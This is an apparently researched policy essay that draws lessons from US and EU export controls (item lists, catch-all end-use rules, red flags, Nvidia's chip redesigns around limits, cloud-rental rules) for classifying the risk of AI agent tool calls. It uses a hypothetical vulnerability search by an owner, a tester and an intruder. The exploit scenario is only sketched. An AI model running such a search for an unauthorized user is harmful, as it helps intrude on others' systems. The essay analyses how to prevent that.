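# Export-control lessons for classifying the risk of AI agent actions

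## Two ways to classify a dual-use action

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking a series of actions with software tools. Each action, such as running a command, sending a message or deleting a file, is a tool call. Many tool calls are dual use, meaning they can serve both legitimate and harmful ends, so a company that offers an agent has to decide which ones to allow and for whom. Governments have long made the same decision about dual-use goods under export control, the body of law on which goods may leave a country and who may receive them. They have mostly based that decision either on what the good is or on who wants it and for what use.

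A search for software vulnerabilities, the flaws that let an attacker into a program, shows why the decision is hard for agents. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), which announces wider access for security teams, gives the example of the request "find vulnerabilities in my code", which may lead to a patch or to a break-in. Suppose three people type it: the owner of a web shop, a tester the shop has hired to look for holes, and an intruder who has copied the shop's code from a badly protected server. For each of them, the agent lists the files, reads the login code, notices that the program puts a customer's input straight into a database query, writes an input that exploits this, and runs it against a local copy to confirm that it works. Two of them have innocent reasons for that last step, since the owner wants proof before paying for a repair and the tester has to show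 the client something. The agent's logs are identical in all three cases, and the patch or the attack comes later, possibly without the agent. The word "my" doesn't help either, because the intruder can type it as easily as the owner, and the honest tester types it about somebody else's code.

The three differ in authorization, which is permission for a particular action from the owner of the system or data, or from the person giving the task. The shop owner can authorize herself, the tester has authorization by contract (only for the systems that the contract names), and the intruder has none. Authorization is a fact about people and property, so inspecting the search itself cannot reveal it. For example, OpenAI prohibits the creation of malware, which one can often recognise from the product, but it also prohibits "unauthorized testing", which differs from authorized testing only in lacking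 permission.

A rule for agents can block a benign action (a false positive) or allow a harmful one (a false negative). Refusing every vulnerability search wrongly blocks the owner and the tester, while allowing every search lets the intruder through. A rule based only on the tool calls must treat all three people the same, so even careful tuning will only trade one error for the other. OpenAI concedes that earlier restrictions of this sort caused friction for people working in good faith.

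### Item, end use and end user

The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021) dates the modern American system of export control to 1940, when Congress let the President restrict exports of military equipment. The controls expanded to civilian goods in 1942. Today the Department of State licenses munitions, and the Department of Commerce licenses dual-use goods through its Bureau of Industry and Security. In *Part 730*, the Bureau defines a dual-use item as one that has civil uses as well as uses in the military, terrorism or weapons of mass destruction. Its rules, the Export Administration Regulations, require a licence on three different grounds.

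Item-based classification assigns risk by what the good is, regardless of who uses it or why. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a list entry for certain "neural computers". End-user-based classification assigns risk by who receives the good. Shaw, in *WMD Nonproliferation*, imagines an American maker of vehicle parts receiving an ordinary-looking commercial enquiry from the Beijing Power Machinery Institute, which was under US sanctions over missile proliferation when Shaw wrote. The maker has to check the customer's name even if the mere brake pads it sells are on no control list. End-use-based classification assigns risk by what the good will be used for. According to CSET, the United States added such "catch-all" rules in the early 1990s for widely available goods that can help make missiles or nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

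End-use and end-user rules are legally distinct, but both depend on the circumstances of the deal, which an exporter has to find out from someone. Checking a good against a list requires only its datasheet. The Bureau defends its very long list on the grounds that technical parameters give "precise, objective criteria", so exporters can usually look up the answer themselves instead of waiting for officials to interpret vaguer criteria. This is a good defence, but a datasheet is the same for every customer, so it can't show whether a particular sale is risky.

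### How an exporter classifies a shipment

American exporters use all three grounds, in a set order. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 732*, a guide to the regulations, frames the exporter's task as five questions: what is the item, where is it going, who will receive it, what will they do with it, and what else do they do? The guide lays out 29 steps, several of which concern only foreign re-exporters or paperwork. The steps that decide whether a shipment leaving the United States needs a licence come in four stages.

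The exporter first determines which agency has jurisdiction over the item. If the State Department's Munitions List describes it, State's rules apply and the exporter does not need to check the Commerce list. Other agencies control exports of a few other goods. For example, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission controls exports of vacuum pumps made specially for separating uranium isotopes. The Commerce regulations exclude most publicly available software and technology but still cover some encryption software.

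If the item is subject to the regulations, the exporter looks for it on the Commerce Control List. The list has ten categories, from nuclear materials to aerospace, and each category has the same five groups: equipment, production and test gear, materials, software, and technology. Each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 4 to Part 774—Commerce Control List Order of Review* sets the order of the search. The exporter picks the likely category and group, checks the entries for items that used to be on the Munitions List, which override all others, and then reads the remaining entries in the group. An item that matches no entry is designated EAR99, which the Bureau describes as a "basket" for everything left over. Exporters normally classify items themselves, though they may ask the Bureau for a ruling. If they misclassify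 an item, they still need any licence it requires.

The exporter next checks the destination. Each entry lists its reasons for control, such as national security or nuclear nonproliferation, and the exporter looks these up on the Country Chart, a grid with countries as rows and reasons as columns. An X in the cell for the destination country and a listed reason means that the shipment needs a licence unless a published exception applies. Exporters don't need to use the chart for EAR99 items.

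The last stage applies to every item, including EAR99 goods, regardless of the results from the list and the chart. The exporter must check whether any party to the deal is under an order denying it export privileges, whether the country is under embargo, and whether the end use or end user is prohibited. The exporter must also look for red flags, which are signs that the stated purpose or buyer may be false. The exceptions that can let a listed item ship without a licence are mostly unavailable at this stage. Even so, the Bureau reports that only a relatively small percentage of exports require a licence application.

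### A pressure transducer and a pump

A pressure transducer is a gauge that turns the pressure of a gas or liquid into an electrical signal. The Department of Energy's *HRP Training Aid* gives its export-control number as 2B230. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 738*, the 2 stands for materials processing, the B for test, inspection and production equipment, and final digits in the 200s for nuclear nonproliferation. Shaw notes that the semiconductor industry uses these gauges and that uranium enrichment plants need them.

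The eCFR's *Part 774—The Commerce Control List*, the government's online text of the list, limits this entry to transducers that measure absolute pressure. The sensing element, and any seal that touches the gas, must be made of or protected by aluminium, an aluminium alloy, aluminium oxide, nickel, an alloy with more than 60% nickel, or a fully fluorinated polymer. If the full scale is below 13 kilopascals, the error must be less than 1% of full scale. Otherwise, the error must be less than 130 pascals when the transducer reads 13 kilopascals. These tests cover only the transducer's technical properties and don't consider who is buying it. For example, a nickel transducer with a full scale of 10 kilopascals is in the entry if its error is 0.5%, but not if its error is 2%.

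Whether an export needs a licence then depends largely on the destination. For items with this nuclear marking, the Bureau of Industry and Security requires a licence to every country except certain members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of states that coordinate nuclear-related exports. In a 2014 rule (published on govinfo), the Bureau lifted the requirement for Estonia and six other members but kept it for China, which is also a member. So an exporter can send the accurate gauge to a chip factory in Estonia without a licence but needs one to send it to a chip factory in China, even if the gauge will be used for a harmless purpose.

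The item list determines which exporters must apply for a licence. Officials can still approve the export, and their decision depends largely on its end use. The review factors in the eCFR include the risk of diversion (the transfer of a good from the approved user or use to a forbidden one) to nuclear explosives work, and whether the importing country keeps its nuclear activities under international safeguards.

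Pumps are used in almost every industrial process, throughout chemical weapons production and in uranium enrichment, according to the Department of Energy's aid on pumps. The control list has entries for several kinds, including large high-vacuum pumps and pumps that have either multiple seals or no seals and whose wetted surfaces resist corrosion. Another entry covers industrial pumps that take a motor of five horsepower or more, but it requires a licence only for North Korea and, in the current text, Pakistan. A two-horsepower cast-iron water pump with a single shaft seal matches none of these entries, so it is EAR99 and can go to a waterworks in Estonia or China without a licence. The same pump needs a licence if the exporter knows it will serve an enrichment plant outside international safeguards, because the nuclear end-use rule covers all items subject to the regulations, as a Bureau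 of Industry and Security training deck states.

| Shipment | Ordinary factory in Estonia | Ordinary factory in China | Plant in China that the exporter knows will enrich uranium outside safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate nickel transducer | No licence | Licence | Licence |
| Small water pump | No licence | No licence | Licence |

The transducer stays on the list even when its end use is good, while a bad end use brings the pump under control. Whether the pump is controlled also depends entirely on what the exporter knows or what the Bureau has told it, so an exporter who is told only that the pump is for a waterworks, and sees nothing odd about the order, will ship it.

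### What counts as the item when an agent acts

An agent ships nothing, so anyone applying the export method to its actions has to decide what replaces the good. Some of the Bureau's five questions apply fairly easily. The end user is whoever gives the agent its task, the end use is what that person will do with the result, and the destination is roughly the system on which the agent acts. Authorization fits less well. The government that enforces the export rule also issues the licence, so it can check the licence against its own files. Permission to attack a web shop comes from the shop, and the company running the agent may never have dealt with the shop.

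The question "What is it?" is awkward to answer because "it" could refer to at least four things: the model, the tool, the single tool call or the whole task.

Classifying the model is most like classifying a machine. Somebody measures what the model can do once, before anyone uses it, and the result holds for every user. OpenAI made this kind of judgement in February 2026 when it described its new GPT-5.3-Codex as its most cyber-capable reasoning model so far. But the class applies to everything the model does, so a shop owner who wants a spelling mistake fixed is using the same "item" as an intruder.

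Tools are a finer unit, and some of them look easy to list. A program that only scans for known vulnerabilities could have an entry much like the transducer's. But the agent in the example didn't need a scanner. It read files and ran a test with the same general-purpose tools it would use to add a discount code to the checkout page. A command line is even harder to classify, since a user can do nearly anything with it. Listing it would mean that most legitimate work needs permission, but omitting it would leave almost any action on the computer uncontrolled.

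That suggests classifying each tool call, which is at least something definite to examine. A call that uploads customers' card numbers to an unfamiliar server looks bad on its own, but most calls in a vulnerability search are more like the water pump. Export law has no single rule for whether to classify the parts or the whole. Under the eCFR text, a kit of firearm parts takes the class of its most restricted part. But SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, points out that a basic machine-learning algorithm usually falls outside the controls because it has so many applications, even where the finished model built on it would fall inside them. If the kit rule were applied to an agent, a task would take the class of its riskiest call. This works well for the card numbers. In the vulnerability search, however, the riskiest call is the test of the exploit on a local copy, which is part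 of both the owner's task and the tester's task, so the rule would put both tasks in the same class.

The whole task is the unit closest to what people actually care about, and American law has something like a precedent for classifying by it. As CSET explains, the regulations forbid "U.S. persons", including companies, to support the development of certain weapons anywhere in the world, even when the AI model they use is open source or entirely foreign. The rules control the activity, so nobody has to classify the model. However, they name a short list of forbidden ends, and whether a project is building a missile doesn't depend on who approved it. Whether the vulnerability search is acceptable does depend on permission. Classifying by task would separate the owner and the tester from the intruder only if the company running the agent could find out whose code it was. The company would also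 have to find out before the agent finished the task, because by then the intruder would have the exploit.

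## Catch-all rules on weapons end uses

Catch-all rules can subject even the small water pump to export controls. They are the closest export law comes to a rule that could separate the shop owner's vulnerability search from the intruder's. They work only if somebody finds out the item's intended use, so much of the law concerns who has to find out and how hard they must try.

### Iraq's purchases and the first rules

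In *"Catch All" Controls*, Nilsson (2000), then an official at the Commerce Department, recalls that the US government realised in the 1970s that common goods needing no licence could help a foreign government build weapons of mass destruction, even though the US control system was one of the broadest in the world. The government introduced a catch-all for nuclear end uses in the early 1980s. Around the time of the Gulf War of 1990–91, it discovered that Iraq had been using low-level dual-use goods to make missiles and chemical and biological weapons.

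The United States responded with the Enhanced Proliferation Control Initiative, which extended the nuclear approach to these other weapons. *Historical Background of Export Control Development in Selected Countries and Regions* (Aoi, 2016) dates its launch to December 1990 and attributes it to the collapse of the Soviet Union. But that collapse came a year later, so Nilsson's explanation fits the dates better.

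The initiative also made up for a large relaxation of the lists. The Commerce Department processed 175,000 individual licences in 1980 and fewer than 13,000 in 1999, and by 2000 more than 95% of American exports were not on any list, according to Nilsson. Listing everything Iraq had bought would have undone much of that relaxation, since ordinary factories buy the same things. A catch-all let officials leave the goods uncontrolled until someone connected them with a weapon.

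Aoi writes that the war also revealed "destabilizing exports" to the region from Britain, Germany and France, which pushed the members of the European Union towards common rules. The EU adopted a catch-all rule in 1994 and added one for military end uses in 2000. Japan adopted a catch-all rule in 1996.

### Knowledge, red flags and letters

The current American rules are in Part 744 of the Export Administration Regulations. *§ 744.2 Restrictions on certain nuclear end-uses* covers work on nuclear explosives, from research to maintenance. It also covers reactors and fuel plants that are not obliged to accept international inspection or that fail to meet that obligation. The most sensitive parts of the fuel cycle, such as reprocessing and isotope separation, are covered with or without inspection, so a pump for an enrichment plant needs a licence even if inspectors visit the plant. A short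 list of countries is exempt. § 744.3 covers missiles, other rockets and certain drones, and § 744.4 covers chemical and biological weapons.

Under all three rules, an exporter needs a licence if it "knows" that the item will be used for one of these purposes. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) defines knowledge to include awareness of "a high probability" that something is true or will happen. Investigators may infer that awareness if a person consciously disregarded known facts or deliberately avoided learning the facts.

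The definition gives no figure for a high probability. BIS's *Revised "Knowledge" Definition, Revision of "Red Flags" Guidance and Safe Harbor* (2004) proposed replacing the phrase with "more likely than not", as judged by a reasonable person in the exporter's position. An exporter that reasonably estimates a 60% chance that a shipment will end up in a missile factory would have knowledge under the proposed wording, but under the existing wording its lawyer could argue that 60% is not high. BIS thought the difference unimportant because, in its experience, companies already treated the two phrases as equivalent. The older wording was still in force in October 2024, when the law firm MassPoint PLLC quoted it in a note for banks.

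According to BIS's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, an exporter that sees no red flags may generally rely on what the customer says and has no duty to verify it. The supplement gives 29 examples of red flags, including a small bakery that orders several sophisticated lasers, a buyer who offers cash for a very expensive machine, and a freight forwarder named as the final destination. Many of the later examples concern advanced chips. When a red flag appears, the exporter must inquire and then reconsider all the information it has. If it still has reason for concern, it should drop the sale or submit the facts to BIS, usually as a licence application. It must not "self-blind", for example by telling its sales staff to discourage customers from discussing end use. The supplement is guidance and does not change the regulations, but an exporter that ignores it creates evidence from which investigators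 can infer knowledge.

When the initiative began, exporters told the government that they did not know which end users and end uses worried it. Nilsson reports that the government created the "informed" process in response. Its best-known instrument is the is-informed letter, which tells a named supplier that a specific transaction now needs a licence. Under the nuclear rule, officials can send one when they see an "unacceptable risk" of use in, or diversion to, a forbidden activity, without having to show that the supplier knew anything. Only the Deputy Assistant Secretary for Export Administration can issue or direct such a notice, but it can start as a phone call if a signed version follows within two working days. The AI company Anthropic received a letter of this kind in June 2026. A supplier that has received no letter must still apply for a licence when it knows of a forbidden use.

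### A pump for a buyer who cannot say what it is for

Suppose a trading company in China orders thirty small cast-iron water pumps from an American seller, who can normally export them there without a licence. The seller asks what the pumps are for, and the company replies that it cannot say.

The reply looks like reluctance to discuss the end use, which is the first red flag on the list, but there may be an innocent reason. Dealers buy ordinary pumps for stock, and BIS wrote in 2004 that it expects a less thorough inquiry from a distributor of off-the-shelf goods than from a manufacturer of specially ordered equipment. The current red flag for an unknown final user also applies mainly to goods that the supplier customises or installs. If the company cannot say what flow or pressure it needs, its unfamiliarity with a product it still wants is a second red flag. Having little or no business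 background would be a third.

The seller now has to ask about the end use, the end user and the final country. BIS prescribes no questionnaire, but the seller could sensibly ask who will run the pumps and at what address, what liquid they will move, whether they will stay in China, and why the buyer needs thirty. The seller should then compare the answers with what it knows about pumps. For example, a cast-iron pump suits a waterworks much better than a plant that handles strong acid.

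If the trading company produces an order from a city waterworks and the pumps suit the job, the seller has explained the red flags and can ship without a licence. If the company stays vague, the seller should cancel the sale or apply for a licence. Officials reviewing an application would consider whether the pumps suit the stated use, whether that use suits the buyer, and whether the buyer has a history of clandestine procurement.

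BIS warns that a seller who ships with the red flags unresolved runs "the risk of having had 'knowledge'", but doing so does not automatically violate the nuclear rule. If the pumps are later found in an enrichment plant, investigators may infer from the ignored signs that the seller was aware of a high probability of this, which would make the unlicensed shipment unlawful. The same decision on the same evidence would not break the rule if the pumps went to a waterworks.

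Other versions of the case are clearer. If the buyer's engineer mentions a centrifuge hall to a salesperson, the seller needs a licence to ship, even if the salesperson never tells the manager, because BIS can attribute an employee's knowledge to the firm. If BIS has sent the seller an is-informed letter, the seller needs a licence whatever the buyer says. If the seller learns of the centrifuges only after delivery, the delivery remains lawful because the rule depends on what the seller knew at the time, but the seller would need a licence to send spare parts afterwards.

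A company that runs an AI agent could handle the vulnerability search in much the same way. It would accept the words "my code" until something conflicted with them, such as a copyright notice naming a business unconnected with the account, and then ask for an explanation. The hired tester could produce a contract, the intruder would have to forge one, and the shop owner would probably never be asked. But an intruder who deleted the notice beforehand would pass the check, just as a pump buyer with a plausible story about a waterworks would.

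### Controls on what Americans do

The rules so far apply to someone who exports an item. eCFR's *§ 744.6 Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"* instead controls what US persons do, by banning unlicensed "support". The ban covers support for making, operating or repairing chemical or biological weapons anywhere, and nuclear explosives and missiles in specified groups of countries. It also covers support for whole plants that make chemical weapons ingredients, and for military intelligence bodies in China, Russia and several other countries. A 2021 rule on govinfo traces the current version to the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which directs the President to control such activities.

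Support includes moving foreign goods between foreign countries. It also includes any contract, service or job that the person knows "may assist or benefit" the forbidden use, such as financing, freight forwarding or negotiating a sale. For example, an American engineer living in Dubai would need a licence to repair a German pump at a nerve-agent factory, even though no American product is involved. The threshold is also lower than for exports, because the engineer has to know only that the work *may* help. The nuclear export rule applies when the exporter knows that the item *will* serve the forbidden use.

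This rule is a better model for agents than the rules on exports because it covers services, but it is also easy to broaden. BIS can inform US persons that an activity needs a licence because it "could involve" support for a prohibited end use, including by publishing a rule that applies to all of them. In October 2022 it used this power for work on advanced chip production in China. CSET observes that this treated helping a chip factory the same in law as helping a nuclear weapons programme. The wider scope required exclusions, and the current text exempts clerical work and most individuals employed by companies headquartered in the United States or certain allied countries. The section as a whole still does not cover a foreigner abroad who works with foreign goods and has no American employer.

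### The European triggers

Article 4 of EU Regulation 2021/821 also controls unlisted goods, but it gives the exporter's judgement less weight. It applies to goods intended for weapons of mass destruction or their missiles, for military use in countries under an arms embargo, or as parts for military goods exported without permission. The table compares what happens under each set of rules, using the count of national laws in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Information Note* (2026).

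| Situation | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| The government informs the exporter of the risk | Licence required | Authorisation required |
| The exporter knows of the forbidden use | Licence required | Exporter must notify the authority, which decides whether to require an authorisation |
| The exporter only has grounds for suspicion | Exporter must resolve the red flags, or else drop the sale or go to BIS | Authorisation required in 16 of 27 member states (in Belgium, only in some regions) |

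In the United States, an exporter's knowledge alone creates the licence requirement. A European exporter who is aware of a forbidden use has to report it and wait for a decision from the authority, which may have intelligence on the buyer. The third row matters most for the trading company, because a seller in that position rarely has more than a suspicion. An Austrian seller with good grounds for suspicion needs an authorisation, but a German seller with the same grounds does not, unless the authority informs it or it becomes aware of the actual use.

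The EU has no full counterpart to the American control on persons. Its closest equivalent is a control on technical assistance. According to *New EU Export Controls*, by the law firm Bird & Bird, a provider needs a licence if the authority has told it that the listed goods it is helping with may be put to a forbidden use.

### What is known about results

Official figures do not show how often catch-all rules have kept goods out of weapons programmes. *Export Controls* (2006), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office, found that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had not systematically evaluated its dual-use system. BIS measured how quickly it handled the first steps of a licence application, but not whether the controls protected anyone. Nor did it routinely analyse unlicensed exports, which made up most of the trade under its rules and are the trade that a catch-all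 is supposed to police. Officials told the auditors that they had tried to devise measures of effectiveness but had failed because other agencies did not cooperate. One senior official argued that "it stands to reason" that the controls had limited some parties' access to technology, which is plausible but is inferred from how the rules ought to work.

GAO also examined the watchlist of about 50,000 names that BIS uses to screen licence applications. It found that the list omitted 147 known violators, suspicious end users and terrorist organisations, five of which BIS had barred from exporting. This matters for catch-all rules because an exporter that submits a doubtful order relies on BIS to recognise the buyer. The Commerce Department disagreed with the findings, but GAO stood by them.

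A newer audit, GAO's *Export Controls* (2025), recommended better workforce planning and information sharing. According to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs Better Communication About Export Licenses With Other Agencies, GAO Says* (2025), BIS had made no long-term staffing plan since 2016, although its workload had grown greatly. In its 2026 budget request, BIS (2025) reported that each enforcement officer had an average of 26 cases and 19 leads. BIS had a reason to stress the burden because it was asking for money, but the auditors' account also suggests that the burden was heavy.

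Enforcement has increased. BIS's *Annual Report to Congress* for the 2025 fiscal year lists 65 criminal convictions, 53 administrative actions, $108 million in civil penalties and 455 warning letters. These totals do not separate out weapons end uses, and they include very different cases, such as a drug conspiracy that used drones and a stolen-vehicle operation. Nearly nine-tenths of the civil total comes from a $95 million penalty against the chip-design software company Cadence. Cadence had exported to parties on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that exporters need a licence to supply with specified items. Mondaq's *BIS's 2026 Enforcement Agenda Takes Shape* (2026) describes a smaller case about unlisted goods, in which the German engineering company Exyte paid $1.5 million, but this case also involved the Entity List. So BIS punishes sales of unlisted goods, at least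 where it has already named the buyer, but neither case shows that a seller can spot an unnamed buyer's weapons project.

BIS also completed 1,840 checks on end users in 73 countries that year, all but 54 of them after shipment. A check after shipment can reveal diversion and help BIS warn other sellers, but it comes too late to stop the original delivery.

The number of licence applications is also hard to interpret. In 2003, only 149 companies and other entities applied for the kind of licence that an exporter needs because of what it knows about a sale. Perhaps few exporters met suspicious buyers, or many did but noticed nothing. Others may have refused the sale, which is the purpose of the rule, but refusals don't appear in the count. A refused buyer may also have obtained the goods from another supplier or through a front company.

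### Objections and replies

Exporters originally complained that the rules put the burden on the party with the least information. A pump maker has no intelligence service and may never see the factory where its pumps end up. The letters and published names were meant to answer this complaint, as was the principle that an exporter who sees no red flags need not investigate. Another reply is that sellers often know things officials do not. A seller can tell that a machine is wrong for the buyer's business, and when a sale needs no licence, it may be the only party outside the buyer's circle to examine the order beforehand. This seems to justify asking sellers to react to odd orders, but it is a weaker reason to hold them responsible for buyers with plausible stories. The letters can help with those buyers only if the government already suspects them.

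Another objection is that vague duties deter lawful trade. Nilsson conceded that catch-all rules had "at times imposed a burden" on government and industry. In 2004 BIS argued that its new definition would add little burden, because a business that has reason to believe a sale needs a licence will either apply or give up the sale, however the rules define knowledge. This was a reasonable defence of the new wording, but it also supports the objection, since some of the abandoned sales must be harmless.

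Exporters who apply for a licence instead of giving up the sale have to wait. The US-China Business Council (2026), which represents American companies that trade with China, calculates from BIS figures that the average licence took 38 days in 2023 and 62 days in 2025. It adds that 82% of companies with pending licences were waiting to sell items for which non-American suppliers had comparable alternatives. BIS replies that 62 days is well within the 90-day legal benchmark and that a 43-day government shutdown slowed its work. These figures cover all licences, including those for listed goods, so they show the burden of applying rather than how many sales the catch-all rules prevent. Even a much faster licensing process would be awkward for an AI agent, which may finish a vulnerability search in minutes.

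In 2004, BIS proposed a safe harbour as its main remedy for vagueness. An exporter would report the red flags and how it had resolved them, and BIS would usually answer within 45 days. If BIS agreed that the red flags were resolved, it would not penalise the exporter over them, provided that the exporter had hidden nothing and did not actually know of a forbidden use. BIS also proposed to lengthen the list of red flags from 12 to 23, because it thought more examples would leave less to guess. The list later grew to 29, but each added example gives sellers another thing to check.

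States also apply the rules unevenly. *Public Comments* (Wolf, Kilcrease and Helder, 2022), on cooperation between the US and the EU, describes the European catch-all power over embargoed countries as "rarely used and undefined". The number of member states applying the optional suspicion trigger rose from eight in 2022, according to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Information Note* (2022), to 16 in 2026. Part of that increase may only reflect better reporting. Italy is listed as a "no" in 2022 and a "yes" in 2026, but the Italian decree behind the "yes" has been in force since 2018. The Netherlands moved from "yes" to "no", and Germany and France have not adopted the trigger. The other two triggers bind all 27 states, but they depend on the exporter's awareness or the authority's warning, both of which a buyer with a good cover story will try to prevent.

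## How controls on chips and weapons parts were evaded

Evading a catch-all rule usually takes a cover story, but a manufacturer can avoid an item list without deceiving anyone by making a product that falls just outside an entry. Nvidia, the American company whose chips dominate AI, did this twice under US controls on exports to China.

### Chips built to fit under the limits

The United States chose an item list for these chips partly because end use had become hard to establish and a list avoids that problem. In its 2023 revision of the original rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, the Bureau of Industry and Security told commenters that China's policy of merging its civilian and military industries had made purely civilian sales much harder to identify.

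The original rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), added entry 3A090 in October 2022. The entry covered chips that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more and scored at least 4,800 for processing performance. The score is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, so a chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second scores 4,800. The exchange rate mattered because developers train large AI models on thousands of chips at once, and slow links leave the chips waiting for each other's results.

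Nvidia's A100 met both tests. It performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it scores 4,992, and its links run at 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia made the A800 for Chinese customers. HotHardware's *NVIDIA's A800 Data Center GPU Sidesteps US Ban On Chip Exports* reports that its links ran at 400 gigabytes per second and that it was otherwise almost unchanged. It still scored 4,992, but it failed the first test, so the entry did not cover it. AI Business' *Nvidia Offers Slower AI Chip to China Amid US Export Ban* reports that production began in the third quarter of 2022, so the substitute was ready at about the time the rule appeared. Nvidia later made the same change to its faster H100 and sold the result as the H800.

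Selling the new chips was legal, as CSET points out, and customers gave up little performance. According to Tom's Hardware's *US Prohibits Exports of Nvidia's A800 and H800 to China*, the 2022 limits restricted supercomputers and other large installations but not the performance of the processors themselves. BIS came to believe that the new chips could provide "nearly comparable AI model training capability", the capability it had set out to deny.

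### The October 2023 limits

BIS removed the link-speed test that Nvidia had designed around. It kept the performance score, renamed total processing performance (TPP), and required a licence for any chip scoring 4,800 or more regardless of link speed, which included the A800 and H800.

SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, explains that a builder could get around a per-chip limit by linking many processors, each below the limit, into a supercomputer far above it. BIS could have lowered the limit to 1,600, but CSET notes that this alone would have covered discontinued data-centre chips and consumer gaming chips, which the government did not want to control. So BIS added a second measure, performance density, which is TPP divided by the area in square millimetres of the chip's advanced logic circuits. Newer designs generally fit more performance into each square millimetre, so density is a rough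 proxy for how modern a chip is.

The table gives the 2023 limits for data-centre chips going to China.

| Total processing performance | Performance density | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Full licence |
| 1,600 to below 4,800 | 5.92 or more | Full licence |
| 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 | Notice to BIS 25 days ahead |
| 1,600 to below 2,400 | 3.2 to below 5.92 | Notice to BIS 25 days ahead |
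| Anything lower | | None under this entry |

Chips neither designed nor marketed for data centres are exempt below 4,800, and above that they need only the notice. This adds a little end-use classification to the item list, but it is based on the maker's intended use, not on what a particular buyer will do. Officials can check the intended use from the chip's features and the maker's advertising.

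Several other provisions block simpler ways of changing an item to evade the controls. Exporters must add up the performance of all the chips on a circuit board, so replacing one large processor with several small ones on the same board doesn't avoid the controls. A general-purpose computer that contains a listed chip is also listed, because otherwise a buyer could import the computer to get the chip.

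In 2022, BIS had also tried a broader formula covering any item elsewhere on the control list that reached the same performance. Exporters complained that they might be unable to apply it because, in principle, they had to test every product against the chip limits. BIS replaced it with special paragraphs in nine entries. These are easier to follow, but they don't cover items under entries that BIS didn't think to include.

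### The second redesign

Within weeks, specifications were circulating for three more Nvidia chips for China. SemiAnalysis described Nvidia as "perfectly straddling the line". Tom's Hardware's *No, Nvidia Isn't Breaking GPU Sanctions Against China, Says Analyst* lists the H20 with a TPP of 2,368 and a density of 2.9, just under the limits of 2,400 and 3.2. The L20, at 1,912 and 3.13, was also under both limits. The L2 was above the density limit at 5.2, but its TPP of 1,544 was below 1,600, where the controls begin.

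The H20 also exposed a weakness in density as a measure. Nvidia built it on the same large piece of silicon as the H100 but removed much of the performance. The H20's TPP was lower while its area was the same, so one of the most modern designs had the density of an old one. Its memory could also deliver 4 terabytes per second, more than the standard H100's. Neither limit counted memory speed, which often determines how fast a chip can run a trained model.

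Still, the customer lost much more capability in the second redesign than in the first. The A800 had lost a third of its link speed and none of its processing performance, whereas the H20 had only about 15% of the H100's TPP. A supplier will always design up to a published limit, so the useful measure of a limit is how much capability the supplier must give up to meet it. Nvidia could meet the 2022 rule by reducing link speed, with little loss to the customer, while the 2023 rule limited something closer to what BIS cared about.

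The government eventually restricted the H20 by letter. Nvidia told investors in April 2025 that officials now required a licence to export the H20, and any chip matching its memory or link speed, to China. Officials used the same power as in the is-informed letter, which let them act on a named product without first drafting a new limit. The government later licensed some H20 sales, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced presumed denial with case-by-case review for some advanced chips.

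### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company that could not import an H100 could still rent time on one in another country, send its data over the internet and get back a trained model, while the chip stayed in the data centre.

American export law had long not covered remote access to computing power. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this to an advisory opinion of January 2009, in which BIS concluded that its regulations did not apply to providing computing capacity through the cloud. BIS reaffirmed this in 2014. It also took the view that foreigners could remotely use software on an American server without this counting as an export, as long as they could not download the software and received no code, licence key or controlled technology. The reasoning fits a law about goods that cross borders, but the chip's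 location matters little to a customer who wants a trained model.

The 2023 revision closed part of the gap. It required a licence to sell listed chips anywhere in the world to a company headquartered, or with an ultimate parent headquartered, in China, Macau or another place under a US arms embargo. CSET describes this as the first time BIS used the location of a buyer's headquarters to prevent circumvention. Sellers therefore needed a licence to supply a Chinese cloud company's own data centre in Germany, but the company could still rent the same chips from other providers, including American ones.

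The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) addressed rental in a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The rule is meant to stop buyers from using data centres in third countries to get around the restrictions on shipping, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that an exporter needs a licence to send listed chips anywhere if it knows, as catch-all rules define the word, that they will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or the other embargoed places. "Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total, roughly 760 H100s or 2,400 A100s.

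If a Chinese AI company rents 700 H100s in a data centre in Japan, that comes to about 11 million TPP, which is below the threshold. If it rents another 700 in a second data centre, whether it stays below the threshold depends on whether the two centres are linked, meaning networked to share work and data as a single whole. Linked centres count together, which would bring the total to about 22 million. A customer whose work divides neatly could therefore stay under the threshold by renting in several unlinked centres.

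The rule also covers later changes of use. For example, a data centre that buys chips to serve local hospitals and later offers them to a Chinese customer needs a licence if that takes it over the threshold, even if it was not a party to the original export. Data centres that already provided such services have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain one. BIS separately extended the ordinary licence requirement for listed chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, citing the risk of diversion, but excluded qualifying American-owned buyers.

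The rule therefore combines all three grounds for control, using the list to identify the chip, the headquarters test to identify the customer, and the threshold to describe the use. It does not declare that renting out a chip is an export, and Wiley reads it as narrowing the old position without fully overturning it. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about the legality of earlier rentals "contestable", so providers may dispute how much of that renting was ever permitted. The rule is too new for anyone to know how well it works. Its weak point is probably identifying the customer, because a provider has to know who ultimately owns the company that opened the account.

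### Centrifuge parts described as oilfield parts

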